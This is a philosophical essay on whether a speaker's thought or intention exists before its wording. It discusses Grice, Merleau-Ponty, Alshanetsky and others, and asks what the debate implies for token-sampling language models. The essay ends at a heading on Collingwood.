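# Does a Writer's Intention Exist Before the Words? The Debate and What It Implies for Language Models

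## What it would mean for an intention to come before the words

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether a writer or speaker first has a settled thought and then finds words for it, or whether the thought takes shape in the wording. The disagreement now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce fluent text and it is unclear whether anything in them corresponds to having something to say. Whether such text means anything is a separate question from whether anyone or anything intended something by it, since text might mean something even if its producer intended nothing.

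### A one-line complaint

A tenant has had no hot water for six days. At breakfast she decides to email the letting agent. That evening she types "Could someone please look at the boiler?", finds it too mild and deletes it. She types "I have had no hot water for six days", which is true, and deletes that as well. She sends "This is my third email about the hot water, and nobody has answered the first two." Reading it over, she thinks this is what she wanted to say.

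She might have settled at least four things before she typed that last sentence. The first is the decision to write, which she made at breakfast. The second is the effect she wanted, which was to get a plumber and perhaps to embarrass the agent. The third is the content, which is that two earlier emails went unanswered. The fourth is the wording, "nobody has answered" rather than "you have ignored".

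Any of these can exist without the others. A press officer may get the content from a lawyer and choose only the words. Someone who buys a condolence card has decided to write and wants to comfort the recipient, but may have no idea what to say. A man who wakes with a line of verse in his head has wording but no plan to write anything.

By evening, the tenant had clearly made her decision and settled on a practical aim, but not on the exact wording. It is harder to tell whether she had also settled on the content. Her complaint may have been about the silence all along, and the first two drafts missed it. Or she may just have been cross, in a way that fit several complaints equally well, until she wrote the third sentence and it became a complaint about silence.

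### Four senses of "before"

The word "before" is ambiguous too. Its plainest sense is earlier in time, and an intention can come earlier than the words without influencing them. The tenant may have resolved at breakfast to stay polite and then forgotten about it. The British philosopher Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, describes a similar case, in which a speaker announces that he will use a familiar expression in an unfamiliar way and then slips back into the familiar use.

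A second sense is causal: the intention produces or shapes the words. People sometimes form an intention before acting on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), they need not, since I can wave my arm intentionally without planning to. John Searle therefore distinguished prospective intention, which concerns what one is going to do, from intention in action, which concerns what one is doing now. Even an intention formed well ahead may keep influencing the act as it happens. Pacherie distinguishes distal intentions (long-range ones), proximal intentions (to act now) and motor intentions (which control the movements), and argues that all three operate at once, each with its own form of control. Following Fred Dretske, she treats them as structuring causes rather than triggering ones. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause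 of the ring, and the wiring is the structuring cause because it makes a press produce a ring. On this view, the tenant's wish for a plumber influences her sentence the whole time she is typing. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that an intention causes an act.

A further question is whether the intention's content was already determinate, meaning that it was one particular thought and no other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes an example from Grice's work on reasoning, in which Jill concludes from Jack's being an Englishman that he will be brave. Asked why that follows, she might reply that every Englishman is brave, or only that Englishmen are brave when injured, or something narrower about people of Jack's age. Grice claims that she need not be reporting a premise she had left unstated, and may instead be offering one she is now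 willing to accept. An earlier disposition led her to the conclusion, but it was none of those premises in particular. So an intention could exist before the words and cause them without having determinate content.

Finally, the writer might or might not already know what the intention is. Grice imagines a man who plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but absent-mindedly carries it to the post. As he lifts his hand, he notices what he is doing and may say, "I suppose I must have been intending to put it in." If he is right, a definite intention moved his arm before he knew he had it.

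"Did she know what she wanted to say before she said it?" combines all four questions. A recording of brain activity a second before someone speaks would by itself answer only the question about time.

### The two views at their strongest

A defender of the prior-thought view has to claim only that the content of the tenant's sentence was determinate before she typed it and guided her choice of words. He can admit that she did not recite the sentence silently first, that the wording was open, and even that she could not have told anyone what her complaint was. In one influential version of the view, which goes back to Jerry Fodor, thinking takes place in a "language of thought", where discrete mental symbols combine according to rules (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Putting a thought into English would then be something like translation.

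The tenant's evening seems to support him. She threw out two good sentences, so she must have been comparing them with something. A bilingual person can also make the same complaint in English and Spanish, which would be odd if one wording had created the thought. And if nothing had determined what she would say, it is hard to see why she chose these words over others.

The better defenders of the formation view, of whom the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty is the best known, hold that a thought is not determinate until the writer expresses it. The view is sometimes taken to be the claim that nothing at all goes on in a writer before the words arrive, which is easy to refute. These defenders can grant that the tenant's decision, aim and irritation all existed beforehand and shaped what she typed. They explain the discarded drafts by saying that a mental state can rule out some sentences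 without determining which one she will write. Her irritation was enough to make the boiler sentence feel wrong, but it might have been equally satisfied by "I pay £1,400 a month for this flat", which is a different complaint. Had she written that, she might have felt just as sure that it was what she had wanted to say. The bilingual can translate a thought that someone has already expressed, but this does not show that the thought was complete before its first expression.

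The other side can reply that the tenant had several determinate grievances at once and that drafting only selected among them. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can repeat her evening of drafting, and her feeling of recognition does not settle it either. Grice noticed that when a philosopher has to explain an unclear passage in his own work, he does not answer from memory but makes something "more like a decision" about how to take what he wrote. Grice regarded such cases as very special, but if they are common, a writer's saying "that is what I meant" is weak evidence of what the writer intended beforehand.

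### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

A communicative intention is an intention to get an audience to believe, feel or do something, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. The idea comes from Grice, who distinguished two kinds of meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called this nonnatural meaning and explained it by what somebody intends.

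The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice illustrates the definition with an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She means that your lights are off if she flashes hers intending:

1. that you believe your lights are off;
2. that you recognise that she intends you to believe this;
3. that your recognising it be part of your reason for believing it.

Grice arrived at these conditions by considering cases that looser definitions wrongly count as meaning something. With only the first clause, a man who plants B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, would count as meaning that B did it, even though he has told the detective nothing. The second clause rules out this case but not that of Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants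 her to believe it. But the head would convince her whether or not she recognized his intention, so Grice would not say that Herod meant anything by it in the relevant sense.

To find what was missing, Grice compared two ways of informing Mr. X that Mr. Y has been too familiar with Mrs. X. A photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing would do so only if he thought the person showing it was telling him something, not just doodling. One therefore means something by showing the drawing but not by showing the photograph, and the third clause captures this difference.

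Grice then extended the account from beliefs to other effects. Pointing at the door to make a visitor leave can mean something, but throwing a pound note out of the window to lure a greedy visitor outside does not. The audience must have control over the effect, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond and is not merely a cause of the response. A grunt that made a peculiar person blush would mean nothing, even if he blushed only because he recognised what the grunter wanted.

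Grice also counted only what he called the primary intention as part of what someone means. If I give someone information to get him to act, the action I want is not part of what I meant. The tenant meant that two emails had gone unanswered, not that a plumber should visit, although she hoped one would. The visit would have been part of what she meant if she had sent "Could someone please look at the boiler?" On Grice's account, what someone meant depends on which effect they primarily intended, so neither the email's content nor that part of its aim can be settled without the other. Anyone who accepts this and also holds the formation view has to say that the communicative intention itself stayed partly open until the sentence existed.

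In 1968 Grice revised the definition's first clause for statements, so that the speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes something. Stephen Schiffer objected that a speaker can have all three intentions while hiding one of them. In his example, adapted in the encyclopedia, Alice sings raucously to get Bob out of the room. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also wants him to think, wrongly, that she is relying on the noise. Schiffer denies that Alice means that Bob should leave, and he requires the relevant intentions to be common knowledge between speaker and audience. He also dropped the third clause, because the speaker's intention sometimes plays no part in convincing the hearer. When Rachel has forgotten an acquaintance's name and Roger says "Rose," she believes him because the name jogs her memory. Schiffer's definition still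 depends on the effect the speaker intends to have on an audience.

All this concerns speaker meaning, which is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Sentence meaning is what the words mean in the language. When a driver is low on petrol and her passenger says "Pat's is nearby", the sentence means only that Pat's is nearby, but the passenger means that the driver can fill up there. In 1957 Grice tentatively suggested that sentence meaning could be explained by what people generally intend by a sentence. His later account also relied on linguistic rules that speakers follow implicitly, and the encyclopedia entry concludes that this account does not fully reduce sentence meaning to intentions. There is also a dispute about whether words can have a sentence meaning when nobody meant anything by them.

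None of this commits Grice to the prior-thought view. He said he did not want to be "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought explicitly formulated intentions were comparatively rare. We usually take people to intend what their words normally convey, and use the context when we are in doubt. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, we assume he does not want a bicycle pump. The encyclopedia entry says of its own words that they "just occurred to us as we wrote them", and defends Grice by arguing that speakers can reason without determinate premises, or below the level of awareness. Grice's definition specifies the kind of intention that speaker meaning requires, but leaves open when that intention becomes definite.

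### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean something broader than having intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality. So do intentions, but an intention is a particular state of mind with a special role in bringing about action. The tenant's annoyance is about the agent's silence, but it is not an intention to do anything. Similarly, evidence that something inside a model represents a certain word would bear on intentionality, but it would take a further argument to show that the model intends to write that word.

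### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through many layers of calculation that adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into a probability distribution. After "The cat is on the", the token "mat" might have a high probability and "of" almost none. In a step called sampling, software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. The tenant's sentence would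 take about twenty repetitions of this process. The numbers that govern the calculation, called parameters, are set during training and do not change while the model writes. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

A system that outputs one token at a time may still have settled more than the next token. The tenant also typed one letter at a time. The procedure fixes the order in which the words appear, but not what the activations represent while the model computes the next one. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the general mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano, for example, is a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. A critic would have to show that next-token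 prediction cannot support the capacity in question. Nor does a well-organised paragraph prove that the model planned it, since models can reproduce passages from their training data, in which case whoever wrote the original may have organised it.

Because a language model samples its words, it may answer the same request with one email that begins "This is my third email" and another that begins "I have now written three times". The wording was not settled before sampling. The content may have been, if the activations favoured a complaint about unanswered emails both times. Or it may have been as open as the wording, if a different first token would have led to a complaint about the rent. Anyone with access to the model can run it again from the same starting point, which is impossible with the tenant. Researchers can also read the activations and alter them to see whether the text changes,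 and in some models they have found representations of later words before the model outputs them.

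## Merleau-Ponty's argument that speaking completes the thought

Merleau-Ponty argued for the formation view in a chapter on speech in *Phenomenology of Perception*, published in French in 1945. The book belongs to phenomenology, a tradition of describing experience as it is for the person who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, he typically looked for an alternative to two opposed theories by criticising an assumption they share. He begins the chapter this way.

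### Two theories of the word

One of the theories treats speaking as a kind of reflex. On this theory, words we hear or say leave traces in the brain or mind, which psychologists called verbal images, and a stimulus or association sets one of them off. Nobody is really speaking in this account, and Merleau-Ponty compares its speaker to an electric lamp that starts to glow.

Work on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, had already cast doubt on it. Some patients could easily say "no" to a doctor's question when they meant it, but could not say the word as an exercise. They evidently still had the word, so they must have lost a way of using it. Other patients, who could not name colours, could not sort them either. They would collect several blue ribbons correctly, then add a pale green or pink one because the last blue had also been pale. Researchers concluded that these patients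 could no longer see a ribbon as an instance of a category, and that losing the colour names was only one symptom of this.

Such cases encouraged the opposite theory, which he calls intellectualism. On this theory, the speaker first recognises the ribbon as blue in an inner act, and the word "blue" is only a wrapper for the finished thought. This is a form of the prior-thought view.

Merleau-Ponty objects that both theories leave the word itself without meaning. On the reflex theory, a cause produces the word without involving any concept. On the wrapper theory, the meaning belongs entirely to an act of recognition that could have happened without the word. The wrapper theorist must also explain how the word appears once the thought is complete, and can do so only by using the mechanisms of the reflex theory.

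A defender of finished thoughts can answer this objection by saying that "blue" has a meaning because English speakers use it for blue things, whether or not the word helps anyone recognise blue. Merleau-Ponty replies that convention cannot come first, because people must already be able to communicate in order to set one up. He may be right about how language began, but this does not show that someone who has inherited the conventions needs the word in order to have the thought.

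### Why a thought seems to press toward expression

Merleau-Ponty also argues that speaking completes the thought. If thoughts were complete without words, as the wrapper theory holds, it would be puzzling that they tend toward expression, that even a familiar object seems indefinite until we remember its name, and that so many writers begin a book without knowing what they will put in it. He answers that people do not fully have a thought until they have formulated it aloud, on paper or in inner speech. For the speaker, he writes, speech "does not translate a ready-made thought; rather, speech accomplishes thought."

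Merleau-Ponty argues that thought moves forward in flashes and that we make it our own by expressing it. A thought that tried to do without words would drop out of consciousness as soon as it appeared. When he makes out something in the shadows and says "It's a brush", he recognises the object by naming it, rather than by matching it to a concept he already had in mind and then finding the word.

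We may also feel pressure to speak because words help us hold on to a thought that is already complete, just as repeating a phone number keeps it in mind without creating the number. Merleau-Ponty considers something like this. He asks why words should be easier to recall than thoughts if we have to reconstruct the words each time as well, and he points out that a written formula is useless to anyone who cannot already interpret it. Neither reply answers the phone number example, because we can rehearse the sounds of words, and written words stay on the page while we attend to something else. Words would therefore be useful even to someone whose thoughts were complete without them, so the pressure to speak fits both views. The writers he discusses are better evidence, although they show only that people often lack a finished thought in advance.

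He also argues from the listener's side. The reader of a difficult philosopher has to know the words already, yet she may come away with a thought she could not have produced alone. If words could only awaken thoughts she already had, she would never learn anything from a book. She also does not work out the meaning like an unknown in an equation, because she cannot tell how the passages fit together until she has grasped the philosopher's central concern. At first she may notice only a tone or a style.

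An opponent can answer that a new arrangement of familiar parts is itself a new thought. Such an arrangement is enough to tell the letting agent that two emails went unanswered. Merleau-Ponty accepts that listeners need no real effort to follow everyday talk. He is thinking mainly of works that change what their words mean, and the opponent's answer is less convincing for those.

### Speech as a gesture

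Merleau-Ponty compares words with gestures to explain how they could carry a thought. When a man shakes his fist, we see the anger in the gesture rather than infer it as something hidden behind the fist. In the same way, an orator does not consult a separate thought as he speaks, because "his speech is his thought." He also does not picture the words before saying them, but finds a word much as his hand goes straight to the place where something has stung him.

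Merleau-Ponty uses "thought" narrowly here. He denies that the orator explicitly represents to himself what he is talking about, but the orator may still be intelligent, attentive and on topic.

The comparison between speech and gesture has a difficulty. When one person shakes a fist at another, both can see the room they are in, but a sentence may be about something neither can see, such as a tax treaty. Merleau-Ponty answers that earlier acts of expression have left behind a stock of shared meanings, and that a new sentence works as a gesture within this stock. But languages differ, so the link between words and meanings looks arbitrary. He speculates that words have an emotional sense that makes them less arbitrary than they seem, so it may be no accident that a language with "nuit" for night has "lumière" for light. This is the weakest step in the chapter, and he offers hardly any evidence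 for it. His argument that gestures are partly conventional too is stronger. Kissing someone to show love, he says, is no more natural than calling a table a "table". If people can still see affection in a kiss, the fact that words are conventional does not by itself stop them from working in the same way.

He also appeals to music. Nobody thinks a sonata's meaning exists apart from its sounds, and the idea of music without sound is absurd. He thinks thoughts are inseparable from words in the same way, so he has to explain why a thought without words does not seem absurd to us.

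### Speaking speech and spoken speech

Merleau-Ponty's explanation is that speech leaves a sediment. Once someone has managed to express a new thought, its meaning settles into the language, and others can use it without repeating the effort. Writers build on what other writers have said about a world they share, whereas each composer has a new world to present. Merleau-Ponty calls speech that uses these established meanings "spoken speech" and speech that first brings a meaning into existence "speaking speech." His examples of speaking speech include a child's first word, a lover discovering what he feels, and a philosopher or writer saying something for the first time.

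Most talk is what Merleau-Ponty calls spoken speech, which expresses thoughts that somebody has already put into words. The words come easily and a complete thought seems to lie behind them, as in a way it does, but only because of that earlier expression. We then take this familiar case as the model for all thinking. We can also recall such thoughts silently, and we mistake the silence for an inner life independent of language, though it is "buzzing with words."

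This explains well why the prior-thought view seems obvious, but it also makes Merleau-Ponty's own view hard to refute. If someone reports having a complete thought before speaking, Merleau-Ponty can always say it was left over from earlier speech. Such reports can't count against his view without an independent way to tell a leftover thought from a new one.

The argument may not cover the tenant, whose sentence "This is my third email about the hot water" is almost pure spoken speech. Merleau-Ponty says in a footnote that only authentic speech, another of his names for speaking speech, is identical with thought. Some commentators, including Thomas Baldwin and Andrew Inkpin, think he is distinguishing two kinds of utterance. If they are right, the tenant's complaint may have been complete before she typed it, and the formation view would apply to poets and philosophers but not to someone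 reporting a broken boiler.

Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Ontology of Language and Expression*, argues that speaking speech and spoken speech are two aspects of every utterance. Even the most original writer has to work with inherited words, and nobody completely finishes learning a word, because each new context slightly changes what it means to them. Kee also asks for whom a meaning is new. The lover who finds the word for his feeling changes his own understanding of love but not the language, whereas a great philosopher may change both. A remark that means little to one listener can be a revelation to another, or to the same listener years later. We therefore cannot sort utterances once and for all into creative and uncreative ones. The creative side is just easiest to see in the child and the poet.

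This seems the better account of how language works, and it makes the argument apply to the tenant again, but only in a weak sense. Her sentence may slightly change what "nobody has answered" means to her. That does not mean her complaint was unsettled until she wrote it, since people can use a word in a new context while knowing exactly what they are going to say.

Kee adds that only a machine ever says the same thing twice, because a machine says nothing at all. Whether or not a machine says nothing, exact repetition does not distinguish a language model from a human writer, because the model's words are sampled, so they can vary even when the prompt is the same.

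### What changes in *The Prose of the World*

He returned to the subject in *The Prose of the World* (Merleau-Ponty, 1973), an unfinished manuscript from 1950–51 that was published after his death. Its opening chapter is called "The Specter of a Pure Language". The spectre is the idea that a speaker encodes a thought which is already there, and Merleau-Ponty still rejected it.

In these years, Merleau-Ponty changed his account of how words have meaning, drawing on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Saussure held that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from the other signs in the language. The French word "mouton", for example, covers both the animal and the meat, whereas the English word "sheep" covers only the animal because English also has "mutton". If Saussure is right, a word cannot contain a meaning that is separate from those of other words. Saussure's work also gave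 Merleau-Ponty a better way to explain how old words can state a new thought. The speaker uses them in a way that shifts the relations between them, which Merleau-Ponty calls "coherent deformation" in a related essay. For example, when people began to use the dating term "ghosted" for friends and employers, they changed what it meant to say merely that someone had not replied.

This is a clear improvement on the emotional sound of "nuit". But it is a theory of what words mean, and a defender of the prior-thought view could accept all of it. Reaching the formation view requires the further claim that thoughts, like words, get their content from contrasts within a public language. Anyone who believes in a language of thought will deny this.

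### What comes before speech

*The Operative World*, a thesis on Merleau-Ponty's theory of meaning, traces his work of the 1950s to a problem in his 1945 book. In the book, experience already makes sense before anyone talks about it, but thought needs words, which leaves it unclear how perception and language are related.

His discussion of the tacit cogito shows this. "Cogito", Latin for "I think", refers to Descartes's argument that because he thinks, he exists. Merleau-Ponty calls this a spoken cogito because we both read the argument and reach its conclusion through words. But the words would mean nothing to us if we were not in contact with our own lives before any speech. This silent contact is the tacit cogito, and we notice it mainly in extreme situations such as the fear of death. It becomes an "I think" only once it has "expressed itself", and before then it is not a thought that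 only needs words. So he accepts that there is consciousness before language, but that does not tell us what, if anything, comes before a particular sentence.

Merleau-Ponty describes what precedes speech in two different ways. In some places he calls the intention that starts someone speaking "a certain lack", and says that pure thought amounts to an emptiness and a momentary desire. In others he writes of an "unformulated sense" that comes out in speech, and of an intention that goes beyond the available words, so that the speaker has to catch up with it.

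Komarine Romdenh-Romluc and Donald Landes rely on passages of the first sort, together with the claims that speech accomplishes thought and that the orator does not think before speaking. Romdenh-Romluc takes Merleau-Ponty to mean that thinking a thought is the same as expressing it, so that private thinking is silent speech. Before the thought is expressed, there are only "inchoate feelings", which take shape as someone writes or talks. Landes, who translated the book into English, describes a "vague fever" that has no content if it stays unspoken. On his reading, the right words feel right because they relieve the fever, not because they match anything in it.

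Walsh, in *The Sound of Silence*, thinks these readers have conflated two claims: that a thought needs expression to become determinate, and that there is no conscious thinking before the words, spoken or silent. Walsh attributes only the first to Merleau-Ponty, and supports this reading with Merleau-Ponty's account of perception. From a distance, a patch of sunlight on a garden path may look like a flat stone. The walker sees something, though not yet clearly, and how it looks prompts her to move to get a better view. Merleau-Ponty, following Edmund Husserl, calls this relation motivation. Unlike a mere trigger, a motive works through the sense it has for the person. For Walsh, the unformulated sense motivates a sentence as the unclear view motivates a closer look. He also compares it to a pirouette that a dancer starts but fails to finish. She has not performed a pirouette, but her movement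 was not random.

Merleau-Ponty's text poses difficulties for both Walsh and Landes. In the sentence that mentions an unformulated sense, he adds that in speech it "is truly created as sense", which fits Landes's reading. Walsh answers that this refers to public, shareable sense, and that the experience beneath needs language to be known but not to exist. Landes has to explain how a speaker could try to catch up with an intention that had no content.

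Apart from the question of interpretation, Walsh argues that a vague feeling is not specific enough to explain why one wording seems better than another. Landes could reply that feelings can be selective. A hungry man may turn down soup and toast before leftover curry appeals to him, although he did not have curry in mind. But writers reject sentences as inaccurate, which the man would not say of the soup, and this difference favours Walsh.

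Walsh's account favours the prior-thought view only slightly. Walsh borrows Donnchadh O'Conaill's point that a motive usually leaves several responses open. Someone who wants a better look at a bottle on a table, for example, can move in various ways. Similarly, the unformulated sense could lead to more than one sentence, and it becomes fully determinate only in the sentence the speaker settles on. The result is a version of the formation view in which the words can fit or fail to fit a sense that preceded them.

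### Three objections

A woman who cannot remember the word "colander" may still know what object she means. She can draw it, say that it is for draining pasta, and reject the word "sieve". The psychologist William James, whom Walsh quotes, noticed that the gap left by one missing word feels different from the gap left by another. Merleau-Ponty describes the search for a forgotten name as something we do with the body, on the tip of the tongue and not in the mind. This may be a fair description of the search, but she still knows what the word refers to. So he is wrong that a familiar object stays indefinite until we recall its name, and wrong if he means that recognising a thing always consists in naming it. The objection has limited force against his wider argument, because the meaning of "colander" is already familiar to her and she can express it in other words. He could give up the claim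 for familiar things and keep it for new thoughts, where the search is much more puzzling, as the philosopher Eli Alshanetsky has argued.

The next objection is that the tenant's discarded drafts seem to show she already meant something. In his discussion of motivation, Merleau-Ponty says that what a motive leads to makes the motive clear, and so seems to have been there all along. This could explain why the tenant felt, on reading her final sentence, that it was what she had wanted to say. But it cannot explain why she deleted the boiler sentence, because she had not yet written the final sentence and so could not read it back into her earlier state. Rejecting a draft is therefore better evidence of prior content than recognising the finished version. It may not be evidence of much content, though, since she rejected the boiler sentence only for being too mild.

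The third objection is that the bilingual's complaint seems to be the same thought in English and in Spanish. Merleau-Ponty sometimes suggests that it would not be, saying that the full sense of a language never translates into another and that people who speak several languages always live in one of them. This is plausible for a poem, but the complaint is true in the same circumstances in either language and calls for the same response from the agent. Elsewhere he is more moderate. He says that once someone has expressed an idea such as the quadratic equation, later expressions add nothing to it and take nothing away, and that translation is possible because a silent consciousness surrounds all language. On this account, a thought first needs some wording but no particular one, which is all that the formation view requires.

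### What first-person description can establish

Much of this argument relies on what speaking is like for the speaker. Such evidence can refute general claims about what people are aware of. If an orator truthfully reports that he said something without consciously rehearsing it, then speaking does not require conscious rehearsal. Careful description can also distinguish having nothing to say from having something to say but no words for it.

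Merleau-Ponty's argument cannot show that there was no determinate thought outside awareness before the words. Jesse Prinz, whom Walsh quotes, agrees that sentences in silent speech constitute thoughts, but holds that they come from unconscious representations which already correspond to what the sentences mean. Speaking would presumably feel the same whichever of them was right. Merleau-Ponty answers that a thought without any expression would "not even exist for itself". This rules out a conscious thought, but the representations Prinz proposes are unconscious.

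Reports about earlier thoughts are also open to doubt. Peter Carruthers suspects that when people seem to remember a wordless thought, they are quickly interpreting what they must have been thinking. Walsh suspects that philosophers believe all thinking is inner speech because they are unusually practised at putting things into words. Either could be right, and more introspection will not settle which, particularly if Walsh is also right that attending to an unworded thought begins to make it definite.

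Merleau-Ponty drew on clinical cases as well as introspection. He discusses a patient called Schneider, who hardly spoke unless questioned and could speak only if he had prepared his sentences in advance. Since this need to prepare was part of Schneider's disorder, the case is a good argument against the idea that fluent speakers recite prepared sentences, but the prior-thought view requires only prepared content. Merleau-Ponty also uses the patients who could neither name colours nor sort them to argue that language and thought are two expressions of a single underlying capacity. Losing both abilities together is weak evidence for this claim, because one injury can damage both, and later studies of people who reason well after losing most of their language count against it.

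## How we can search for words for a thought we cannot yet state

The woman who could not remember the word "colander" knew what she was looking for, but it is harder to see how anyone can look for the words for a new thought. In *Articulating a Thought*, Eli Alshanetsky (2019) discusses someone at a philosophy seminar who suddenly sees an objection to the speaker's argument but cannot say what it is. After a long struggle and several false starts, he writes down a sentence that he recognises as the objection he had all along. Articulation, in this sense, means finding words that the thinker accepts as stating what he had in mind.

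Matt Weiner points out in his review of *Articulating a Thought* that philosophers of self-knowledge have mostly tried to explain how people know their own thoughts so easily. Locke held that we simply perceive what we think. Richard Moran holds that we learn what we think about a question by making up our minds about it. Neither account explains why the man at the seminar has to struggle to put his thought into words.

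### Three claims that cannot all be true

Alshanetsky presents the difficulty as a conflict between three claims:

1. People can often articulate a thought they have, sometimes easily and sometimes with difficulty.
2. To find the right words, they must already know what they are thinking.
3. They cannot know what they are thinking until they find the right words.

Each is plausible in the seminar case. If the man did not know what his objection was, he would have nothing to compare his sentences with and no reason to cross any out. If he did know, he could presumably just say it. The puzzle resembles one in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how Socrates can search for something without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

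The conflict depends on a principle about circular knowledge that Vaibhav Gaddam sets out in *Thinking and Speaking*. If I know a shop is shut because I know it is Sunday, I can't have needed to know the shop was shut to know it was Sunday. The man at the seminar seems to break this rule, because he knows his sentence is right from knowing his thought, and knows his thought from knowing the sentence is right.

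The puzzle arises only when a thought seems to be there before the words and the thinker can't tell exactly what it is without them. It does not arise for someone who sees a cat and says "There's a cat", because they did not have to identify the thought first. Nor does it arise for a mathematician who thinks in pictures, who may know what she is thinking without words.

### Whether there was a thought to find

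One solution is to deny that the man had an objection before he worded it. Alshanetsky calls this deflationism, and it amounts to the formation view applied to these hard cases. A moderate deflationist compares the man to someone who starts with a rough plan and works out the details later. On this view, he began with a specification for an objection to the speaker's view, which was that it exploit a tension in one particular claim. Any sentence that meets the specification will feel right to him. A radical deflationist says that he had no specification either. He had only started thinking, and he accepted a sentence because he chose to or because his thinking had reached a natural stopping point.

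Alshanetsky argues against both by supposing that the man comes up with a different objection while he is searching. This objection also counts against the speaker's view, exploits a tension in the same claim, and may be just as good. The man can still say that it is not the one he was thinking of. If he had only been working through a checklist, he should have accepted it, because it meets every requirement he could have listed. It would also have completed any project he might have set himself. Alshanetsky concludes that the man must have had a particular thought that the new objection did not match.

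This is better evidence for the prior-thought view than the tenant's rejection of the boiler sentence, which could have come from a checklist that included "not too mild". But the argument shows only that what guided the man went beyond anything he could have listed. It might still have been less than a complete objection, just as a hungry person can turn down soup without having another dish in mind.

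Gaddam defends a version of the radical view. Alshanetsky had objected that our thinking cannot come to rest before we recognise the right words, because recognising them is what brings it to rest. Gaddam replies that our thinking need not come to rest at all. He compares an unfinished thought to a computer file that someone keeps returning to, saving a new version whenever they make some progress. A formulation seems right if it fits the direction the thought is taking. A student may therefore agree that his professor has stated his objection and later decide that she had not, because his thought has moved on. This is a sensible account of how people change their minds about what they meant. However, a direction that already excludes one good objection and allows another has a good deal of content, so Gaddam's view is closer than it first appears to the view that the thought exists before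 the words.

### Whether we infer or remember the thought

If the man had a thought, he might have worked out what it was. On what Weiner calls the Aristotelian theory, he starts with incomplete knowledge, such as the topic of his objection and how it relates to other thoughts, and infers the rest. On the Socratic theory, he reminds himself of a formulation he was aware of all along, or puts together information he already had.

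Alshanetsky replies that these theories describe other activities. We infer a thought from clues when we have forgotten it, as when we find "ask M. about Thursday" in our own handwriting and try to work out why we wrote it. We remind ourselves of a formulation when we want a new way to say something we have already put into words. The man at the seminar has not forgotten his objection, and he has never put it into words.

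Another theory is that some unconscious process compares the words with the thought and produces a feeling of rightness, which gives the writer a reason to accept them. Alshanetsky rejects this too, because he thinks most of our reactions to a draft are not based on reasons. In his view, we see that a sentence is wrong much as we see that a colour is wrong.

### Recognising a thought without being able to describe it

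Alshanetsky's own solution centres on a comparison with colour. Someone looking at a shirt can say that it is dark red and perhaps that it matches another shirt he owns. He may also be able to pick out the same shade later and tell it apart from another dark red. He does not infer this from his description, which fits both shades. According to Alshanetsky, the viewer has stored a signature of the shade, which is whatever the different experiences of it have in common.

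In the same way, the man at the seminar has implicit knowledge of his objection, which he reached more by seeing a flaw than by reasoning. He can recognise a correct statement of the objection but cannot yet produce one. He gains explicit knowledge only when he has the words. So Alshanetsky can deny that we must already know explicitly what we are thinking to find the right words for it.

That explains how the man rejects the wrong sentences, but not where the right one comes from. Alshanetsky says that an unconscious process supplies words that seem relevant to the thought. The man consciously tries to start this process by trial and error, then arranges the words it supplies on the page. He still experiences the sentence as his own because nothing in him obstructs or censors it. Weiner likens this to spontaneous expressions of emotion, where we don't work out which action would best express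 what we feel.

Gaddam thinks that this gives articulation too small a role. If an unconscious process has already made the thought ready for words, it is unclear why the man needs to write anything. Alshanetsky answers that the process runs in parallel with the writing. This seems right, but it weakens the case that the thought was finished beforehand, because part of what makes the man able to state his objection would then develop as he writes. Alshanetsky can say that only the thought's format changes, not its content. A deflationist will doubt that format and content can be separated so neatly.

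Léa Salje (2025), in *Saying what one thinks*, also thinks that format is the problem, but her example starts with a less orderly thought. A shopper in a supermarket has a thought that makes him sad, though he can't say what it is. It has something to do with a friend and her work. He considers whether he is bored with hearing about her job, and decides that this is close but not right. Then he remembers the look she gave him as they parted, and he can state the thought: she is deeply unhappy in her job, and will do nothing about it because she cannot see that it is worse than a joke. None of these words was hard to find. Salje concludes that the thought was at first "a mere jumble of associated contents" and that he had to work it into a form that a sentence could express. But it is hard to see how a jumble could already have contained the explanation that "because" introduces. The shopper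 may have started with the friend, the look and the sadness, and found the explanation only as he put it into words.

Weiner also doubts whether the original thought was determinate. Suppose someone has a vague idea, later learns a formal system, and finds a statement in it that seems to fit the idea exactly. She cannot have had all of that statement in mind before she knew the system. Alshanetsky needs cases in which a person had no way to express a thought and later found words that added nothing to it. Weiner worries that there may be no such cases, because words may always add something to the thoughts we had no way to express. Alshanetsky has no independent way to show otherwise, since the only description of the original thought is the sentence that came later.

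### Collingwood on finding out what one feels

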